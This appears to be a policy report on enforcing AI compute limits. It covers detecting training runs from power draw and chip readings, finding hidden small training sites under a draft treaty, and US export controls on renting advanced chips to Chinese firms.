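1. Divide the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how far the power at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz stands out from the typical level.
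3. Find the path through the frames with the highest total score, subtracting a penalty whenever it moves to a different frequency.
4. Divide the total by the number of frames, and flag the facility if the result is above a set limit.

The limit was set so that only 1% of simulated facilities without a large training run exceeded it. Inference can produce a brief peak at one frequency, but the peak soon moves to another, and the penalties for such jumps keep the score low.

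When the operator did not try to hide, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs, even with very large drift in their rhythm. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% with moderate drift.

A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as bad, because it blends the high and low parts of a typical cycle.

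The rhythm indicates what kind of work the chips are doing, but in a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude that power draw constrains the amount of hidden computation only weakly unless the inspector has further information about the work.

### Watching for a whole day

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding a training run, most of which barely affected the detector. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, so an inspector who checked only once would probably miss it.

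A training run lasts for weeks or months, and each day contains 288 five-minute observations. Flagging a facility after any single positive result would catch more runs, but it would produce too many false alarms to be useful. If each observation has a 1% false-alarm rate and observations are independent, a facility with no large training run would have a 94% chance of at least one false alarm each day.

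Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the evidence from all the observations. Let p be the share of training-free observations that score at least as high as the one in question. The detector starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it, after each observation, by

1 / (2√p)

An observation in the top 1% multiplies the value by 5, and a middling one, with p = 0.5, multiplies it by about 0.7. The detector raises an alarm when the value passes 1,000, which would take five top-1% observations in a row or a larger number of moderately suspicious ones. If a facility does no training, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the inspector watches. This limit assumes that the observations are independent and that the inspector knows what the facility's power use looks like without training.

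With this test, the detector caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, which is consistent with the intended rate of 0.1%.

The remaining 13% of runs escaped detection. For 25 of these 26 runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so the same test would not have caught them even after a month. Whether a run escapes depends mostly on lasting features of that run, and repeated observation helps only when each observation contains some evidence.

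### Readings from the chips themselves

A cloud provider can also use readings that the chips already produce. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of them reveals the customer's code, data or model, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the chips.

They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training runs, almost half of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the rest were other workloads, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier of 400 decision trees, which vote on whether a short stretch of readings comes from training.

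The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of runs it had not seen before. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. It also worked on chip models missing from its training data. Regulators would otherwise have to start again with each new chip generation.

The pattern of hardware measurements over time was essential for telling training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari compared 286 inference set-ups by the number of operations each performed per unit of data moved from memory, and about 35% fell within the range typical of training. Screening methods that rely on fixed limits for a few hardware figures could therefore mistake inference for training.

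They then spent five rounds alternately improving the disguises and the classifier. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught every case. Against unfamiliar disguises it averaged about 95%, but only between 43% and 87% for the hardest group, whose designers had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier. Regulators therefore have a good reason to keep updating their detectors and to keep the details secret.

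These results depend on accurate readings. A cloud customer normally cannot alter what the provider records, but a company that owns its chips could report false figures or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such a company would require tamper-resistant hardware, signed readings and protected monitoring software. In the meantime, an independent meter could help check the readings. On one desktop computer, a cheap smart plug detected extra power use from several disguises that did not appear in the chip's own readings.

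Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided false readings by clamping a current probe around a chip's power cables. From 930 five-second recordings of a single Nvidia H200, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It detected at least 99% of training under three unfamiliar disguises, but only 48% to 88% under a fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%, though they designed the rule with that disguise in mind. Fitting such probes throughout a large data centre would be much more intrusive than installing a meter at the entrance.

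### Concealment as a cost to the violator

A detector can deter violations even if some hidden runs escape it, because hiding a run takes more compute. Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model to the same quality with and without concealment. The most effective concealment needed 93% more compute. A less effective version needed 267% more, and the detector still caught every run hidden that way within six hours.

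Gargiulo and Kulp measured a similar burden on their H200. Their disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same training would take 39% to 226% more chip time.

This cost changes the deterrence condition from the inspection game. Let k be the cost of concealment, which the developer pays whether or not anyone catches it. With g as the gain, b as the penalty and P as the overall detection probability, a hidden violation no longer pays when

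P > (g − k) / (g + b)

In the original example, with a gain of 100 and a penalty of 300, the regulator needed a detection probability of 25%. If hiding costs 60, a probability of 10% is enough. If hiding costs more than 100, it is a net loss even when the regulator never catches anyone.

At the price Erben and colleagues estimate, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so 93% more compute would add about $65 million, which is more than the $50 million gain in the earlier illustration. The extra compute would also lengthen a 100-day run to 193 days on the same number of chips, giving inspectors more time to find it.

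But the developer could also train openly and accept the fine. If it could keep most of its gain after paying California's maximum fine of $1 million, the meter would discourage it from hiding the training but not from breaking the rule. An extra $65 million is also a minor expense for a government that considers a banned model vital to its security. The 93% figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters. Nobody knows whether the burden is as large for frontier models, or whether developers could find a cheaper way to hide.

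### Simulated and measured evidence

The facility-level detection rates are all simulated, and the measured detection rates come from far smaller systems.

| Study | Data | Largest system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings; measured cost of concealment | Simulated facility; one real chip for the cost |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Measured chip readings | 8 chips |
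| Gargiulo and Kulp | Measured current | 1 chip |
| Mishra and colleagues | Measured grid current, with no test for telling training from inference | 100-megawatt site |

For training, Kimpson and colleagues used a power model that Ko and Zhu based on published measurements in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real facilities. It is the weaker half of the simulation, and the false-alarm rate depends on it. If power draw during real inference is more periodic than they assumed, the detector will flag more compliant operators.

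The Dominion site offers some support, since both of its main frequencies fall within the range the detector searches. Better tests will need data that companies rarely release. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reviewed 160 documents and found that almost all simulations of these power swings use artificial load profiles or ones derived from computer logs.

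Real facilities may also have a weaker signal for lawful reasons. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, an American utility, limits a site's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, which includes the whole range the detector searches. A 100-megawatt training site whose power drops by 30% in each cycle would probably exceed that limit, so its operator would have to smooth the load. An inspector could place the meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, where the rhythm is still visible. That would be easy to require when a site is built but harder to arrange afterwards.

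A more basic difficulty is that training looks more like inference as reinforcement learning takes up more of the compute. Ansari warns that the line between the two may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector only for training in which the chips work in step, so it might recognise only part of a modern training process.

### False alarms among mostly compliant clusters

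Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 clusters, of which five are training illegally without trying to hide. With a 96% detection rate, one observation of each cluster flags 4.8 of the five violators on average. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 10 of the 995 compliant clusters, so only about a third of the flagged clusters are violators.

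The table compares this with two other cases, applying each detector's published error rates to the same 1,000 clusters.

| Detector | Violators flagged | Compliant clusters flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power meter, one five-minute observation, no concealment | 4.8 | 10 | 33% |
| Power meter, one day, strongest concealment | 4.4 | 1 | 81% |
| Chip readings, one 30-second observation | 4.9 | 30 | 14% |

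Watching for a day helps a great deal, even though the violators in that row are hiding. If the regulator acted on every five-minute result instead, it would have nearly 2,900 false flags to deal with each day. The day-long test still produces some false flags, because the regulator has to restart it regularly. Without restarts, the running value would shrink during quiet periods, and a training run that began later would take a long time to push it back up. With daily restarts, the regulator could expect about one false flag a day, or some 360 a year.

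The table's figures also depend on false alarms being random, but some facilities would cause them repeatedly. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of non-training load that cycle much as training does, such as regular bursts of user requests. More elaborate detectors flagged every kind at least 97% of the time. If 20 of the 995 compliant clusters ran work like this, the regulator would flag nearly all 20 every day, and longer observation would make it more confident in its mistake.

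People can misread real power data too. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, Dominion at first mistook a 0.4-hertz cycle caused by computing work for a grid-stability fault. Mishra and colleagues warn that fixed alarm limits cause false alarms when a site's normal behaviour shifts, as it does every few days at the training site they studied. A regulator would therefore have to adjust its limits for each facility and keep updating them, using data from periods when it knows no large training run is under way.

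### Following up a flag

Most flags from a single observation are wrong, so a flag should lead to a second check before any penalty. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of real violators and wrongly confirms 5% of compliant clusters. Of the roughly 15 clusters flagged in the first row of the table, about five would remain flagged, and on average one in ten of those would be compliant.

The second check has to use a different kind of evidence, because another power meter would record the same cycle from the same bursts of requests and repeat the error. The regulator could ask the operator what it was running, compare the answer with job records and chip readings, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it produces the same power pattern. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of harmless cycles for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for interference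 from their own equipment. If the operator's explanation does not fit the evidence, an inspector could visit.

Even when the inspector confirms that a cluster is training, the run may be legal. Many facilities will have permission to fine-tune models or train below a compute threshold, and the inspector cannot tell from the meter whether a run exceeds that threshold. To find out, the inspector needs to know how many chips were used and for how long, and so has to go back to rental records or, where the operator owns the hardware, to a count of the chips in the building.

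## A proposed treaty limit: finding small unregistered sites

Meters and chip counts help only at sites inspectors already know about, so a treaty that banned large training runs would also need a way to find undeclared hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty. Its limit for unregistered hardware is so low that inspectors would have to look for sites the size of a small server room.

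### The limits in the draft

The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop work towards such systems until researchers knew how to build them safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not willing to sign it today.

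| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Ban |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared facility, open to inspection |

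The main ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI treaties. Four of them, including this one, ban training above some amount of compute, and the other three set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a lower limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make training runs of the same size produce more capable models.

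The limit on clusters follows from the limit on training. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, under fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency. A single unregistered site could therefore do banned training only very slowly. A lower limit would affect more hobbyists and small companies and be even harder to enforce.

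The draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. That looks too short, since the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take about two years, according to an appendix to the same draft.

### Training one model at many sites

One site with 16 chips trains slowly, but many such sites could train the same model together through distributed training, using the low-communication methods mentioned earlier. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data and only occasionally combines its changes with those of the other sites. This loses some efficiency because the copies diverge between exchanges.

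*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that sites below every proposed registration limit could together train models above every existing or proposed compute threshold.

The draft treaty already forbids this, because it treats chips that work on the same job over a network as one cluster. But a violation would be difficult to prove. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the operator of one small site could deny that it belonged to a larger network.

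MIRI has therefore added a memory limit to the definition of a cluster. A site must now register if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the memory of 16 H100s. Each site has to hold a whole copy of the model, so less memory means a smaller model, which needs more training to reach the same quality. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites by five. The extra sites matter more than the extra cost, because inspectors need to find only one site to begin an investigation.

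### Why a small site stands out on the grid

Satellites are little help at this scale. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that level and missed all four below it. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and has ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Scher and colleagues rated monitoring electricity use as useful only for clusters of about 10,000 chips or more.

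Parshall used American electricity data to test whether utilities could do better, and is considerably more optimistic. Sixteen H100s and their servers use about 16 kilowatts (kW), and cooling adds roughly 60%, for a total of about 26 kW. An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so a site on a home's meter would use as much electricity as about 20 homes. Parshall therefore rules out residential meters.

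A load of 26 kW is less unusual for a business. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. But most businesses use much less power at night, whereas a training site runs around the clock. This difference shows up in the load factor (average load divided by peak load), which is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a training site.

Parshall had measurements for 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kW. Only six of them had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 would need a closer look, which seems manageable. The true number could be quite different, because most of the measured buildings belong to universities and public bodies.

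Utilities already look for hidden loads of this size or smaller. Sacramento's utility flagged homes that averaged more than 3.8 kW and sent lists to the police, who were looking for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that this supplied some 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by more than 80%, mostly with smart meters. It later also compared the power entering each part of the grid with the power that customers' meters recorded.

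These cases are encouraging, but BC Hydro had a financial reason to look, and its comparison detects only electricity that no meter records. It would miss an AI site that paid its bills. To find one, somebody would have to ask utilities to search for customers with large, steady loads.

Monitors further up the grid are less promising. Parshall added the power use of real training jobs to recordings from two California campuses, and grid instruments could sometimes detect the rhythm of the training. But the United States has roughly 200,000 local distribution lines, so one false alarm a day on each would produce about 6 million a month.

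### Sites that only a visit can find

A training site inside a larger business, such as a factory, may share that business's meter, so the utility sees only the combined load. Parshall assumes that utility data would reveal a site that adds more than a fifth to its host's normal electricity use. Inspectors would have to look for smaller additions in person.

By this rule, a host for a 26 kW site must average about 130 kW. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American commercial and industrial sites are large enough. Inspectors do not know which of them, if any, contain hidden chips, so they choose which sites to inspect at random.

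Let N be the number of possible hosts, K the number of covert sites and v the number of hosts that inspectors visit. The chance that they miss any one covert site is 1 − v/N. The chance that they miss all K is roughly (1 − v/N)^K. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 5%, which gives

v = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

A run of 10^25 FLOP would need 13 sites of 16 chips to finish within two years. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to visit 20.6% of the 235,000 hosts, because the chance of missing all 13 would then be about 0.794^13, or 5%. That is roughly 48,000 visits over two years, or 24,000 a year. The table gives Parshall's figures for three sizes of run, calculated from an unrounded number of hosts.

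| Run | Covert sites | Share of hosts to visit in two years | Visits a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 20.6% | 24,112 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2.3% | 2,649 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 0.23% | 267 |

Smaller violations are harder to find because they need fewer sites. When K is large, the formula is close to 3N/K, so a run a tenth of the size takes about ten times as many visits. This is a problem for a treaty with low limits, because random visits work best against very large secret projects. Those projects would also be the hardest to keep secret for other reasons. Parshall estimates that each site would need a technician about once a year, and each additional host adds people who might notice something.

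The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. All three visit counts in the table are lower, so the task is not unreasonably large for a government. But OSHA inspectors know there is a workplace to inspect, whereas almost all of these visits would find nothing. The figures also cover only the United States. If the 13 sites could be in any of several countries, N would include the hosts in all of them, and the number of visits would rise in proportion.

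The two-year period comes from an estimate of how long a training run can usefully last. A developer who trains for too long falls behind others who start later with better hardware and algorithms. Parshall puts the limit at about two years if a treaty slows progress, and at about four and a half months at today's pace. The shorter period would hardly change the number of visits a year, because a developer would need more than five times as many sites to finish in four and a half months, and the sites would be correspondingly easier to find.

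### Runs just above the treaty's limit

Parshall's smallest run is 10^25 FLOP, ten times where the treaty's ban begins. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only two sites. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to visit 78% of all hosts. That is about 91,000 visits a year, three times OSHA's total.

Random visits are therefore a poor way to enforce the treaty between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes DeepSeek-R1.

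Inspectors may not need a 95% chance of detection, though. In the earlier inspection game, with a gain of 100 and a penalty of 300, a 25% chance was enough for deterrence. Reaching 25% would take only about 2,600 visits a year for the 13-site run and about 16,000 for the two-site run. Parshall applies the same deterrence condition and recommends a higher target when developers expect great benefits from a banned model. A treaty against superintelligence should therefore probably aim well above 25%.

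### Failed visits and unknown site sizes

The figures so far assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. Parshall also considers visits that fail because the operator has disguised or moved the equipment, or the inspector overlooks it. If a visit finds a hidden site only half the time, inspectors need twice as many visits, or 48,224 a year for the 10^25 run.

The number of visits more than doubles when there are very few sites. If only one site exists, inspectors have to go through the whole list of hosts more than four times and make 4.6 times as many visits as they would if every visit succeeded. Even this is optimistic, because repeat visits to the same building may fail for the same reason.

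Inspectors also may not know how large the hidden sites are, in which case they have to cover small and large hosts at the same time. Larger sites can hide in fewer places. Fewer than a thousand American hosts use enough power to conceal 2,048 chips, so inspectors could find a run of 10^25 FLOP on that many chips with only 329 visits a year.

| Run | Site size known, every visit succeeds | Site size known, half of visits succeed | Site size unknown, every visit succeeds |
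| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,112 | 48,224 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,649 | 5,297 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 267 | 534 | 804 |

With both problems together, the 10^25 run would take about 97,000 visits a year. The number of visits for each of the two larger runs would still be well within OSHA's total.

Another weakness is the assumption that utility data would reveal any site using more than a fifth of its host's normal load. Parshall tested this with a very simple method that flags a meter if its monthly consumption rises by at least 20% and stays that high for six months. On 804 real meters, the method missed 17% to 26% of the simulated sites that were assumed to be visible. Adding the missed sites back to the list of places to visit roughly doubles the number of random visits. Parshall expects better methods to reduce this, but nobody has measured how well they work.

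The same test flagged 17 of the 804 meters when no training site was there. At that rate, the 943,000 larger commercial buildings would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Each might need a visit, on top of the random ones.

### What finding one site achieves

All these calculations count finding one site as success. But at the 95% level, inspectors would find only about three sites on average, whether the network had 131 or 1,313. If they only removed the chips they found, the larger network would lose less than 1% of its computing power and could continue operating.

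To succeed, inspectors therefore need to trace the other sites from the first one they find. MIRI thinks they may find evidence linking that site to the rest, such as network traffic, but acknowledges that the operator can make this difficult. Purchase records and the people who maintain the equipment might be better leads.

The first site may also look legal. The treaty allows anyone to own up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them, as long as they do not use them for banned training. Around 116,000 American commercial buildings are reported to have a data-centre room, so inspectors would see a lot of lawful servers. Without a way to check what each small group of chips had been used for, they would either accuse many lawful owners or let illegal sites keep operating.

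The timing is more favourable. If all the sites start at once and inspectors spread their visits evenly, they have a 50% chance of finding the first site within about six months. That would leave a year and a half to trace the others before a two-year run ended.

### Governments that hide their own sites

Parshall studied private developers in a country where inspectors can trust the meters. The conclusions do not apply to a government that hides its own project, because such a government could control the utility that supplies the data. Scher and colleagues consider this concern especially serious between the United States and China, since each would suspect the other of hiding chips.

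The draft treaty allows international "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but no more than 20 a year in each country. If inspectors used all 20 on random hosts for two years, they would have a 2% chance of finding at least one unregistered site if there were 131, and a 20% chance if there were 1,313. The inspections are therefore useful only when intelligence or a whistleblower has already pointed to a particular building. The treaty's Executive Council must also approve each inspection unanimously. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

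Each country's own authorities would have to make the thousands of random visits. This could work well against a company that is breaking domestic law. But a rival government would get little reassurance unless its own officials could watch the inspections and check the electricity data.

### Power off the grid and access to meters

The study covers only electricity from the national grid. A site with its own power supply would not appear in a utility's data, and Parshall leaves this possibility for future work. The omission may not matter much for very large sites. About fifty American industrial sites are big enough to conceal 20,000 chips, and they generate roughly half of their electricity themselves. These refineries, steel mills and similar plants already report their generation or output, so diverting a lot of power should leave a discrepancy. Small sites leave fewer such records.

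Parshall also sets aside most of the legal questions. Around 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters that record consumption at least hourly, so much of the necessary data already exists. American law protects businesses from searches less strongly than it protects homes, and inspectors can obtain administrative warrants. But Sacramento's lists of high-consumption homes led to a lawsuit, and a programme that sent inspectors into tens of thousands of randomly chosen businesses would probably face many more. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and warn that legal and commercial obstacles may stop enforcement before the technical limits do.

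### Counting chips from the factory

Inspectors can also work out how many chips exist and subtract those whose owners they know. The difference is an upper limit on how much hardware anyone could be hiding.

Koopmanschap and Barten make a rough estimate of this kind from Epoch AI's data. Manufacturers have produced about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

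With a million chips unaccounted for, inspectors could not rule out the violations in Parshall's study. If each chip were about as fast as an H100, the run of 10^27 FLOP would need 21,000 of them, so the unexplained stock is nearly 50 times what the run requires. The run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 208. Inspectors would have to trace all but one in every 100,000 chips to exclude it by accounting alone. Smuggling makes such precision unrealistic. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had reached China illegally by 2025.

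Inspectors could still use chip records to stop the hidden stock from growing. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Under the treaty, inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory to a declared facility. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible even if treaty limits become much lower, because inspectors know about each chip from the start. They expect the search for existing hidden hardware to become impractical before chip tracking does.

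A fixed number of hidden chips would become more dangerous as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues calculate that if training efficiency keeps tripling every year, the limit for unregistered clusters would have to fall by two-thirds a year to give the same protection, from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. This is partly why the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, including methods for distributed training. Without those restrictions, a site that now draws 26 kW could do the same work two years later with about 3 kW, which is below the level at which Sacramento's utility flagged a home.

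## US controls on remote access to chips: how restricted firms respond

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies' responses are some of the best evidence of how firms behave when a government limits their computing power. These export controls determine who may obtain or use certain chips, but they do not limit the compute used in a training run. A company with enough permitted chips could train a model of any size without violating the controls.

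Firms' responses to export controls can still show which alternatives they try first and how well suppliers check their customers, but they are a poor guide to how often developers would break a threshold law. A Chinese company that evades the controls gets hardware it cannot easily obtain otherwise, while a developer that stays under the EU threshold saves only compliance costs. The Chinese government also has little reason to help enforce American law.

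### From buying chips to renting them

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the first controls, which blocked sales of leading American AI chips. They set technical limits, including one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, companies could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though inefficiently, and manufacturers could understate the exchange speed or make it adjustable after sale. As with a compute threshold, firms had a reason to change the regulated figure while keeping as much capability as they could.

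Firms could avoid the limits altogether by renting access to chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that they did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* reports that iFlytek, an early user of this route, could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips but could rent access to them through third parties.

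Later rentals were much larger. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance apparently trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Tan describes these arrangements as legal at the time.

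It was less clear whether Chinese companies could buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license chip exports worldwide. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on whether Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia then acquired Blackwell chips without the required licences. A spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security said the licence requirement had been in place since 2023. The bureau's guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) said the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never exempted companies with a Chinese parent.

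Direct sales became easier in the meantime. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for chips such as the Nvidia H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exporters had to show that American supply was sufficient, have the chips tested in the United States, and check customers and remote users.

### Proposals to identify cloud customers

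The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have let foreign customers keep renting chips, but US cloud providers would have had to verify those customers' identities and report large training runs. The department could also have ordered providers to restrict a particular customer, or everyone in a particular country, for up to a year at a time. ChinaTalk pointed out that a customer rich enough for a frontier training run could also afford false identification and shell companies.

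The proposal had not led to a binding duty by June 2026, when CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* found that cloud providers still had no obligation to verify customers or share customer information with the government.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would let BIS regulate online access to controlled chips. Tan explains that BIS could already attach conditions to chips sent abroad, but sales to companies operating inside the United States are not exports. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

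### The licensing rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its existing powers over exports to restrict foreign rentals of advanced chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to a significant volume of computing power. The rule covers companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides applications case by case.

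The rule also applies if a data centre begins serving such customers after it has received the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

A separate requirement covers chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

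The licensing limit for remote access is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the limit equals roughly 750 H100s.

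The table compares this limit with two of the reported rentals. It assumes 40% utilisation and treats INF Tech's chips as B200s, which are a little more than twice as fast as H100s.

| Chips | Multiple of the licensing limit | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 750 H100s | 1 | 13 months | More than 10 years |
| INF Tech: 2,300 Blackwell chips | 7 | 8 weeks | 18 months |
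| Tencent: 15,000 B200s | 45 | 9 days | 3 months |

Tan notes that INF Tech had enough chips to fine-tune frontier models but far too few to train new ones. Even so, it could have crossed the EU's threshold in two months.

The rule limits the speed of the available hardware, so nobody has to count the operations in a training run to apply it. A provider can check the chips a customer rents against the limit before training begins. But a customer just below the limit can train for as long as it likes. At 40% utilisation, it could match DeepSeek-R1's estimated training compute in about four and a half months.

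### How the rule adds up computing power

BIS adds up capacity within one data centre and across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The total can therefore cover several buildings, but it leaves out capacity that the same customer rents in unlinked data centres.

A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. Each rental would be below the limit, but the company would have 3,500 chips in total. If it could use them together at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in under three months. Training one model across the five sites might make them "linked", but each provider would have to find out about the others to know this. Separate tasks, such as generating training data or running experiments, would not require linking the sites.

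Affiliates are easier to cover because the rule is based on the ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is treated like its parent. It is less clear when BIS would count several customers of the same data centre together. Its explanation refers to computing power for "companies" in one passage and for "an entity" in another. The difference could matter if ten Chinese customers each rented 100 H100s.

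Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to covered customers from the rest. This could simplify compliance, but a provider might also separate its sites to keep each one below the threshold. The law firm identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

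The licence requirement, like the reporting duty in the 2024 proposal, depends on what suppliers know, but BIS now expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. Suppliers have begun to put pressure on their own customers in turn. In *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, Morales (2026) reports that Nvidia has warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

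The exemption for recommendation systems may be harder to police, because it depends on what customers use the rented chips for and gives them a reason to mislabel their work.

### Comply, move or substitute

A restricted company can comply by using weaker chips or training smaller models. It can try to move its computing to another jurisdiction, or replace some of the computing with another input. It can also break the rules by obtaining smuggled chips.

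A restricted company now gains little by moving from one foreign data centre to another, because the rule applies based on where the company is headquartered, regardless of where it rents chips. It could look for a country whose authorities tolerate evasion, but BIS threatens such countries with import restrictions and tighter controls on chip exports, which gives governments that profit from data centres a reason to enforce the American rule.

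Restricted firms may still be able to rent chips inside the United States. Tan warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese firms to use American data centres, which is why the Remote Access Security Act would cover both. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the research firm's findings, describes another possible response, in which Chinese laboratories train models at home and run them overseas for users. They could then keep their scarce domestic chips for training.

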